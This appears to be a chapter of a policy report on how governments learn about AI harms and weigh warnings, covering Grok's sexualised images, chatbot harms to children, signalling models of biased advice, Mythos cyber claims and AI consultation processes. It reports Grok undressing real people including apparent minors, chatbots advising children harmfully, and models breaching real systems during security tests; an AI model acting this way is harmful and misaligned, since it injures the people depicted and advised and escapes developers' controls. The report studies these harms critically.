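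In late December it became clear that Grok's public account on X, Musk's social network, would undress people in real photos. A user could reply to a woman's picture and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. After Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on December 31, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

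Because the images were public, the non-profit AI Forensics could collect 20,000 of them from the last week of December and New Year's Day. Bouchaud (2026) found in *Grok Unleashed* that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis, and about 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, produced the most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days from December 29. An OpenAI model sorted the sample, and staff checked every image it flagged as showing a child, according to Red Hot Cyber. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about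 3 million of the 4.6 million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

The sample was large enough that the 3 million figure has a sampling error of only about 1%. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on 101 images, and with sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

The estimate depends more on how sexualised images are defined than on chance. CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, whether or not the person had agreed to the image. Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women and conservatively estimated 1.8 million. The two results are compatible, and both numbers are very large. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an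 AI-written entry in its monitor, described all 3 million images in CCDH's estimate as non-consensual, although CCDH had not measured consent.

### What moved xAI

On January 5 the Consumer Federation of America was still asking American officials to investigate Grok. Winters (2026), in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, noted that regulators in India, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe had already begun to act.

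X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on January 8 or 9 (accounts differ). Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12. On January 14, California's attorney general announced another investigation, and X said it would stop Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing.

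The first limit came 147 days after the August letter but about nine days after the surge began. X did not explain the change, but the timing suggests that it was responding to governments, two of which had cut off access to the product. CCDH published its estimate on January 22, too late to have influenced either restriction, though smaller counts had already circulated. On January 7, for example, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported the researcher Genevieve Oh's count of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour.

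The August letter warned of the danger four months ahead and reached officials with the power to investigate. It produced no visible result, perhaps because there were no victims yet and the company had not yet removed the restriction.

The January changes also did not cover Grok's own app or website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still online on January 15. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation in October.

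### Chatbots and children

Children use chatbots in private, so outsiders usually learn of a problem from tests or from families. In March 2023 Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, tested Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, by posing as a 13-year-old girl. The fictional girl said she was planning a romantic trip with a 31-year-old man, and the chatbot gave her tips.

Warnings about Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, began after Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 following months of intimate conversations with one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. At about the same time, Character.AI announced new safety features, including a pop-up that directed users to a suicide-prevention line. In December two Texas families sued, and within days the company announced a separate,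 more restricted model for teenagers.

Child-safety groups then tested whether such measures worked. In April 2025 Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, and Stanford researchers concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. In September ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative reported on 50 hours of conversations between Character.AI chatbots and adults using children's accounts. The groups logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes.

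Official pressure grew that autumn. On September 11 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. Garcia and other parents testified to the Senate five days later. On October 28 two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The next day Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25.

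The decision came a year and a week after Garcia's lawsuit and more than two and a half years after Raskin's test of a similar product. The company attributed it to news reports and questions from regulators. The lawsuits mattered too, because a judge had refused in May to dismiss Garcia's case. Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the cases. A settlement can compensate a family sooner than a trial would, but the public may never see the evidence.

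OpenAI acted faster than Character.AI. It introduced parental controls 34 days after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company on August 26, 2025. By then, OpenAI could see what Character.AI was facing in court.

In a January 2026 risk assessment, Common Sense Media (2026) criticised Grok for "streaks" and relationship levels that unlocked special clothing for companion characters, saying these features encouraged unhealthy attachment. Such slow harms seldom reach incident databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 recorded incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone would report. None of the incident records included a child's own account. Even dramatic cases can be recorded late. The AI Incident Database did not add an 11-year-old's exposure to sexual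 and violent content on Character.AI, dated June 2024, until the summer of 2026.

### What companies object to

In August 2025 CCDH reported that 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT answers to risky prompts were harmful. Critics often object that testers provoke the bad behaviour in such tests. The figure doesn't measure the share of all teenagers' chats that go wrong, and it is a misuse to quote it that way. But a product that claims to protect children should withstand questions that a troubled child might ask. The useful response from a company would be to publish its own figures for how often real children get such answers.

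OpenAI made a different objection in the Raine case, arguing that the complaint quoted selected parts of Adam's chats and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A court is a good place to consider the context of those quotes because both sides can examine the full record. But repeated referrals to a helpline would not excuse any harmful advice ChatGPT gave between them.

On January 14, Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. CCDH's figure does not directly contradict him, since it includes children in swimwear. However, Bouchaud had already documented Grok following an explicit sexual instruction about a photo a teenager had posted of herself.

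Companies can also challenge how researchers obtain data, and a small group can't easily afford a lawsuit or wait two years for a regulator to act. X sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting posts to study hate speech. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, says that X blocked its research into sexualised images (Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*). The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some public data from the largest platforms, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X partly for obstructing that access.

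### Who gets noticed

These groups are most useful to people companies have little commercial reason to study. Only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people Grok undressed probably had no publicist or lawyer. Buolamwini and Gebru likewise found errors that did not show up in a good average score.

But the groups' own records are incomplete. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, cautions that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 involved an unknown developer, often because scam victims saw a fake video but could not tell which tool had made it.

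Private conversations are the largest gap in this tracking. Researchers estimated the number of Grok's public images within weeks, but no outside group could count how many teenagers discussed suicide with a chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI used logs that only it had to estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

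Funding also affects which harms these groups track. AI Forensics relies on core grants from three foundations, and a group with few funders may have to drop a subject when one of them loses interest. The AI Incident Database has looked for steadier income from companies that sell advice on AI risk and compliance. Its *Funding the AIID* offers these partners early access to data and direct input into the database's development. That income could keep the database running, but compliance firms' clients are mostly businesses worried about their own liability. Those businesses may not prioritize harm to people such as a borrower whom a credit-scoring model has wrongly turned down.

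## How far a warning from an interested party can be believed

Almost everyone who warns a government about AI has something to gain or lose by it. A developer may play down a danger to avoid new rules, or exaggerate one to bring in rules that burden smaller rivals. It may also exaggerate a danger to advertise its product, since calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is very capable. Campaign groups and researchers need funding, which is easier to raise when people fear the danger they work on. People who dismiss warnings may also have interests, such as shares in companies that regulation would slow down.

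A source's stake in the outcome is a reason to give its warning less weight, but not to ignore it. The more likely the source would be to give the same warning if the danger were not real, the less weight the warning deserves.

### The arithmetic of belief

Suppose that 10% of the dangers people suspect in new AI models are real. A developer that likes publicity warns about 90% of the real ones, but also about 30% of the false ones. An independent laboratory then checks each warning. It confirms 80% of the real dangers and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones. These numbers are invented to illustrate the method. For 1,000 suspected dangers, they work out as follows:

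| | Real | Not real | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The developer warns | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| The laboratory confirms the warning | 72 | 27 | About 73% |

The developer's warning is still probably wrong, but it raises the probability that the danger is real to two and a half times what it was. The laboratory's result matters more because it distinguishes real dangers from false ones more reliably. If the laboratory finds nothing, the probability falls to about 7%.

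The last step assumes that the laboratory's errors are independent of the developer's. If the laboratory tested only examples the developer had picked, it would repeat many of the developer's errors, and the probability would stay closer to 25%. For the same reason, ten news stories based on one press release count as one warning.

A developer that dislikes bad publicity might warn about only 30% of real dangers and 1% of false ones. If officials thought a danger had a 10% chance of being real, the developer's warning would raise that to about 77%, because it rarely warns without cause. Its silence would lower the chance only to about 7%. Officials should therefore take a reluctant company's warning seriously and give its reassurances little weight.

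How sure an official must be before acting depends on how much would be lost from each possible mistake. Let F be the loss from acting on a false alarm and M the extra loss from failing to act on a real danger. If the probability of danger is p, the average loss from a mistake is (1 − p) × F if the official acts and p × M if the official does nothing. The official should act when p is greater than F / (F + M).

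Suppose a two-week pause would cost $50 million if the model were safe, and failing to pause would cost $450 million if it were dangerous. Pausing is then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 10%, so the publicity-loving developer's warning is enough. If the only available response were a year-long ban costing $450 million, the threshold would be 50%, and the official should normally wait for the laboratory.

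No official has real figures this neat. Frontier developers have issued too few public warnings for anyone to measure their error rates, so the method mainly helps officials decide what to ask.

### Why a biased expert stays vague

The developer in the example warned at fixed rates, but a real adviser chooses her words with the official's reaction in mind. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an expert knows something that a decision-maker does not, and the two want different responses. The expert loses nothing by talking, and the decision-maker can't check what she says.

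In the simplest version, the danger is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The official wants a response equal to the danger. The expert wants a response higher than the danger by a fixed amount b, her bias. The official knows b. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they wanted.

The expert can't be both precise and believable. Suppose b is 0.1, meaning she wants a response 0.1 higher than the official would choose, and the official believes every number. An expert who sees a danger of 0.4 will report 0.5 to get the response she wants. If the official learns to subtract 0.1, the expert will add more. She can still be honest in vague terms, because exaggerating to the next level would raise the response by more than she wants.

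*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) restates the limit on how much a biased expert can convey. She can use N distinct messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b is her bias. With a bias of 0.1, this expression equals 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so she can use at most two.

The expert says "low" when the danger is between 0 and 0.3, and the official responds with the midpoint, 0.15. The expert says "high" when the danger is above 0.3, and the official responds with 0.65. An expert who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. If the danger is smaller, she prefers 0.15 and has no reason to exaggerate.

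With a bias of 0.3, even two messages come to 1.2, so she can convey nothing. To see why, suppose that "low" meant almost no danger. An expert who saw no danger would want a response of 0.3, but "low" would get her roughly 0 and "high" roughly 0.5. She would say "high" because 0.5 is closer to 0.3. The official would know this and respond with 0.5 whatever she said.

If an expert wants a weaker response, as a company hoping to avoid regulation might, a bias of 0.1 moves the division between "low" and "high" to 0.7. "High" then covers only the most serious dangers, while "low" could mean anything from no danger to a fairly serious one. As in the arithmetic above, the company's alarm is more informative than its reassurance.

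Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course, that in this version of the model the expert and the official both prefer the more informative outcome, so vague advice leaves both worse off. He also points out that an uninformative outcome is always possible, because if the official ignores everything the expert says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and the official then has no reason to start listening.

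An expert's bias can also change with the news the expert receives. Jain and Roy give the example of a regional manager who wants a larger division. After an optimistic sales forecast, she has more to gain by exaggerating, so head office learns less from her. By the same reasoning, a developer's assurances about safety may be least informative just before its most profitable launch.

### What makes a warning more credible

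A warning is easier to believe if the person giving it loses something by doing so. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on work by the economists Austen-Smith and Banks, who studied how an expert can convey more by visibly wasting money as well as talking. Officials can learn something from the expense only if the expert would not have paid it to warn of a smaller danger.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked his shares to stay free to criticise OpenAI, which is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right, since sincere people can be mistaken. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos off the general market in April, but it also gained publicity and closer ties with large customers. Outsiders can't tell whether the decision left it worse off overall.

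Lying can also harm the liar. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses an expert who loses more with each further step away from the truth. Legal penalties for false safety statements could have this effect if they were large enough to matter to a big developer.

Officials can also consult experts with opposed biases. Wolitzky describes a simple case in which two experts report separately and, if they disagree, the official chooses a response that both dislike. Neither expert then gains by lying if the other tells the truth. This works only if both experts know the facts and believe that the official would carry out the threat. Campaigners seldom see a developer's internal tests, so AI policy rarely meets the first condition. Agreement between a developer and its usual critics should still count for more than agreement among companies that sell similar products.

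Checking a claim does the most to reduce the need to guess at the motives behind it. If a developer says its model can break into a bank's network, testers can try the model on a copy of one. When a claim can be checked, officials can also learn more from a company's silence. If they know it has test results that could settle a question, and it refuses to show them without good reason, they can suspect that the results are bad.

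Officials could encourage honesty by announcing in advance how they would respond to each kind of finding. Wolitzky notes that a decision-maker who can make binding commitments can achieve more than one who can't. If a company knows that reporting a moderate risk will lead to extra tests rather than a ban, it has less reason to call the risk small.

### GPT-2 and Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use it for fake news and spam. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the largest that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The company had overestimated the danger of that model, although people have since used much more capable models for scams and propaganda. OpenAI gave up little revenue by waiting, since GPT-2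 was a research model with no paying customers.

Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April 2026 was easier to test, because testers can measure how well a model finds flaws in software and writes programs that exploit them. Many people were sceptical at first. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted someone who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had helped publicise the warning, wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

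UK AISI had access to the model and provided an independent check. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a step up from earlier models, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, as Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on June 11, is the fullest public assessment. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. One of the four tests that contributed most to the result was Anthropic's own, but another was UK AISI's set of simulated networks.

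Epoch AI also found that some of the disagreement arose because testers had used two versions of Mythos. The earlier version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, so people who saw no large improvement may have been describing that version accurately.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned.

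Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. The evidence strongly supports the claim about exploiting them, but the size of the advance in finding them is uncertain. An official who dismissed the warning as advertising would have made a serious mistake, because attackers need working exploits to do damage.

### The August 2026 letter on cyberattacks

On August 27, 2026 OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter predicting that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in "the coming months". More than 100 companies had signed it by then, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They asked governments to fund cyber defence and to expand trusted-access programmes faster.

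Some signatories run those programmes, and many others sell security products. The security blog flyingpenguin found no hospital, water utility or government among the signatories, although the letter named hospitals and water plants as likely victims. The blog also complained that the letter contained no incident data. It recommends a competing open-source tool, so it isn't a neutral judge either. These objections justify questioning the requests for money, but they don't show that the forecast was wrong.

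The forecast also had support from people who do not sell AI. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Intelligence agencies have an interest in protecting their own budgets, but they have little reason to help OpenAI find customers.

For weeks, the forecast seemed wrong. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but attacks had not yet risen comparably. On November 3, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents, but *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen attacks increase in line with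 the number of newly discovered flaws.

Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen more than sevenfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total does not show how many. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

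The signatories were right that attacks would become more widespread, but there is weaker evidence that attacks became more sophisticated. The NCSC said in November that attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. That may be changing. On December 1 the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the progress of frontier models.

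The absence of an increase in cyberattacks in the first month was weak evidence against the letter's warning, because victims take time to discover and report attacks. An official who judged the letter in late September would still have called it a false alarm. The signatories also made their forecast hard to disprove. They gave no number, date or measure of sophistication, and cyberattacks often increase anyway. Officials could have assessed the signatories' judgement much better if the letter had predicted that breach reports to a named regulator would double by December.

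In November the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Even with that deadline, no one can judge in 2028 whether the forecast was right without a definition of "AI-powered".

### Warnings of catastrophe

Expert letters about catastrophic risk are harder to judge. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked developers in an open letter to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

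In reply to the March letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues wrote that imagined future dangers distract from harms companies already cause, such as exploiting workers. Later that year, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI start-ups, argued that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competition from open models.

Ng's charge could explain why a chief executive would sign, but it fits the academics poorly. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely. Gebru and Bender's objection is about what deserves attention first, and it could be right even if the risk of extinction is real.

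Some of the claims behind these warnings can now be checked. The March 2023 letter said AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and it has become so in at least one demanding field, security research. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers. Many of the experts also feared that developers would lose control of their models. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin adds that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents show that developers' controls can fail, but they don't show that a model could cause a catastrophe or would resist being shut down.

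Governments can't check the claim about extinction in the same way. The May 2023 statement gave no probability and no date, and a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against the claim. Suppose one theory puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at zero. An official who first thought the theories equally likely would still give the first a probability of about 49% after three years without a catastrophe.

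The rule for acting is not enough to decide the matter either. If a miss would do 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and someone who imagines a large enough loss can use the rule to justify almost anything. Officials should therefore also ask whether a proposed measure would reduce the danger, and what would be lost by adopting it if the danger were not real. They can also ask the experts to forecast intermediate steps, such as the date by which a model will be able to copy itself to a well-defended computer, and to say what result would make them less worried.

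## How governments consult companies, experts and the public

Officials can weigh one adviser's interests against another's only if they consult more than one. Between 2024 and 2026, governments took advice on frontier AI in at least four ways, which differed in who could take part and how much they could see:

| | Who could take part | What they saw | What changed | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
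| EU Code of Practice | Nearly 1,000 participants | Three full drafts | A lot, in both directions | Only in general terms |
| US AI Action Plan | Anyone | A list of topics, no draft | No earlier version to compare | None for individual proposals |
| California expert report | The experts, then anyone | A full draft | Newer evidence in the report, then a broader bill | Yes, at length |
| US order of June 2026 | Companies the White House chose | Private briefings | Longest review cut from 90 days to 30 | A few remarks by the president |

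### Open drafting of the EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act describes the duties of general-purpose model developers in broad terms and leaves much of the detail to the Code of Practice. In July 2024, the European Commission invited developers, other businesses, civil society, copyright holders and academics to give their views on the Code (*Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), and it received more than 430 responses.

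Drafting began that September with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they joined four working groups led by independent experts whom the AI Office had chosen. In each round, participants could comment at a meeting or in writing within two weeks, and the experts then revised the text. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the final version followed three drafts and came out on July 10, 2025, about two months late.

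Discrimination and the sexual abuse of children moved around more than most subjects:

- In November 2024 the first draft named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.
- In December the second draft kept large-scale illegal discrimination on the compulsory list, but created an optional list for other risks to fundamental rights and democracy.
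- In March 2025 the third draft moved discrimination to the optional list. Measures against child sexual abuse material were voluntary too.
- In July the final text named four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider a wider range of possible risks, with discrimination and child sexual abuse material among the examples, and decide which ones their model poses.

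Campaigners therefore recovered part of what they had lost in March. Under the final text, a developer has to consider dangers like Grok's sexualised images of children, but it can conclude that its model does not pose a systemic risk of that kind.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate influence, links the March change to lobbying. Google and Microsoft had both argued, in identical words, that assessing the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination should be optional. The matching text is good evidence that the two rivals coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate, so the drafters could have reached the same view on their own.

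The copyright requirements also became weaker. The second draft would have required "copyright due diligence" on data obtained from others. The third required developers only to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information about that data.

### Who had the drafters' attention

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. It was right about the numbers, since Corporate Europe Observatory counted nearly 400 approved organisations and only about 30 to 40 of them were on the reported list of model developers. But those developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which had reached a fourth round by late March. Civil society groups had a single workshop, held after the third draft, where they heard that only minor changes were still possible.

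In the large meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

On June 30, 2025, ten days before the code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) repeated the charge of privileged access. They wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given such access to a few leading American companies. That month the two campaign groups also complained about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates EU institutions, as Table.Media reported in *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The groups' investigation had found that the consultants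 helping the AI Office run the process had commercial ties to Microsoft, Google and Amazon. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. They could easily have left arguments out of those summaries, even if they had no say over the final text.

Industry complained that the Code went too far. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and described the working groups' leaders as members of civil society. The US government also complained in a letter to the Commission, as Kroet (2025) reported that April in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

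The Commission defended the separate workshops by saying that developers were the "main addressees" of the Code and that the AI Office was ensuring transparency about the workshops. The investigators' sources said that participants never received the promised minutes. The Commission had not answered the investigators' questions by the time they published. Some companies thought the Code went beyond the law, and the final text included an assurance that it would not create new obligations or extend existing ones. The Commission also refused to delay enforcing the act, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

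Developers had a good case for extra time with the drafters, because they know which tests are feasible. The lack of minutes was a bigger problem than the separate meetings, because other participants could not correct claims they had never heard.

Developers also had leverage because the Code is voluntary and needed their signatures. Better minutes would not have changed that. One civil society participant said that the Code would be "a joke" without those signatures, and that the drafters wanted to concede just enough to get them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta still refused to sign.

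### Written comments on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and allowed about five weeks for replies. It gave commenters a list of broad topics, such as energy, chips and security, but no draft of the plan. It received 10,068 replies and published them in April.

The plan came out on July 23. Without an earlier version, we can look for the comments' influence only by comparing them with the final plan, and the large developers had mixed results. Anthropic had asked the government to test advanced models for national security threats, and the plan assigned that work to CAISI. OpenAI had asked for relief from state AI laws. The plan directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds, which is much weaker than overriding those rules.

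OpenAI and Google had also wanted assurance that they could train models on copyrighted work. More than 400 actors, musicians and film-makers opposed them in a joint letter. The plan made no recommendation on copyright, though President Trump sided with the developers in his speech that day.

A match between a comment and the plan is weak evidence that the comment influenced it. Among ten thousand comments, almost any idea an official might have will appear somewhere, and an administration that wanted to outbuild China would have favoured power plants and data centres anyway. The number of comments does not measure support either, because organised groups can send thousands of similar ones.

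More than 90 groups, including unions and consumer organisations, launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan" the day before the official plan was released. In AI Now Institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation*, the institute's directors say that "Big Tech interests" wrote the official plan. Taken literally, that claim fits poorly with the plan's omission of copyright, but faster construction and lighter regulation suited the companies far better than the coalition.

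The White House could have settled some of this by explaining which proposals it accepted and why. When an American agency makes a binding regulation through public comment, it must respond to significant objections, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency does not. This duty does not apply to policy plans or executive orders.

### California's expert group

California turned to experts after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to prepare safety plans, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut their models down. Newsom objected that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for something risky, and so could give the public a false sense of security.

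He then asked three people to lead a study: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group was not neutral, since Li had founded an AI start-up and publicly opposed SB 1047.

The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments for three weeks and released its final report on June 17. Unlike the White House, the group explained its reasoning, with references and lessons from the histories of tobacco, energy and internet security. In the final version, it added newer evidence that models could help novices with weapons. The group took no position on any particular bill.

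Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 mainly to protect whistleblowers and plan for public computing power. In July he added rules on transparency and incident reporting, citing the experts. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

| What the experts recommended | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Public information about safety practices and testing | Requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers to publish reports on new models |
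| Public information about how developers obtain training data | Leaves this out |
| A system for reporting harmful events | Creates one, with a narrow definition of an incident |
| Protection for all workers who raise concerns, including contractors | Gives new protection to some safety employees |
| Outside evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, and gives researchers no legal protection |
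| Thresholds that do not rely on computing power alone | Uses computing power, adds a revenue test for the heavier duties, and requires yearly advice on updates |

Recommendations that mainly required companies to publish documents survived better than those that would have given outsiders more power. A summer version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

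The experts' reasons were public, but the September amendments that narrowed the whistleblower protection followed private talks. A state that publishes its experts' advice could also publish a short explanation whenever its legislators depart from that advice.

### Closed talks on the June 2026 order

The White House held no public consultation on its plan to review frontier models. On May 19, 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, a start-up that works on open models, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they supported the reviews, which would be voluntary.

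The president was due to sign the order two days later. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, the former AI czar, had phoned the president that morning, worried that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing and slow American companies down. According to Fortune, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also led the late push against the order. Trump told reporters only that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

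Trump signed a revised order on June 2. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and made few other substantive changes. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a person familiar with the talks who credited Sacks with the shorter period. It also reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had pushed for the clause against compulsory licensing. But the leaked May draft already contained that clause, so the last-minute calls cannot explain it.

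In this episode, being able to reach the president on the morning of the signing mattered more than being briefed. Two of the leading developers favoured the draft that Sacks helped to stop, so the industry did not simply write its own rules. More than 60 of the president's political allies, including Steve Bannon, had asked him for compulsory testing that same month and did not get it.

A shorter review may still have been the better policy. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, accept that a 90-day review would have been a serious disadvantage in a fast-moving market, noting that companies recently released six models in three months. No public document compares that disadvantage with what testers could find in the extra 60 days.

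The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) then gave developers a formal role by directing officials to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". It listed no role for academics, civil society or the companies that depend on the models. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the August deadline.

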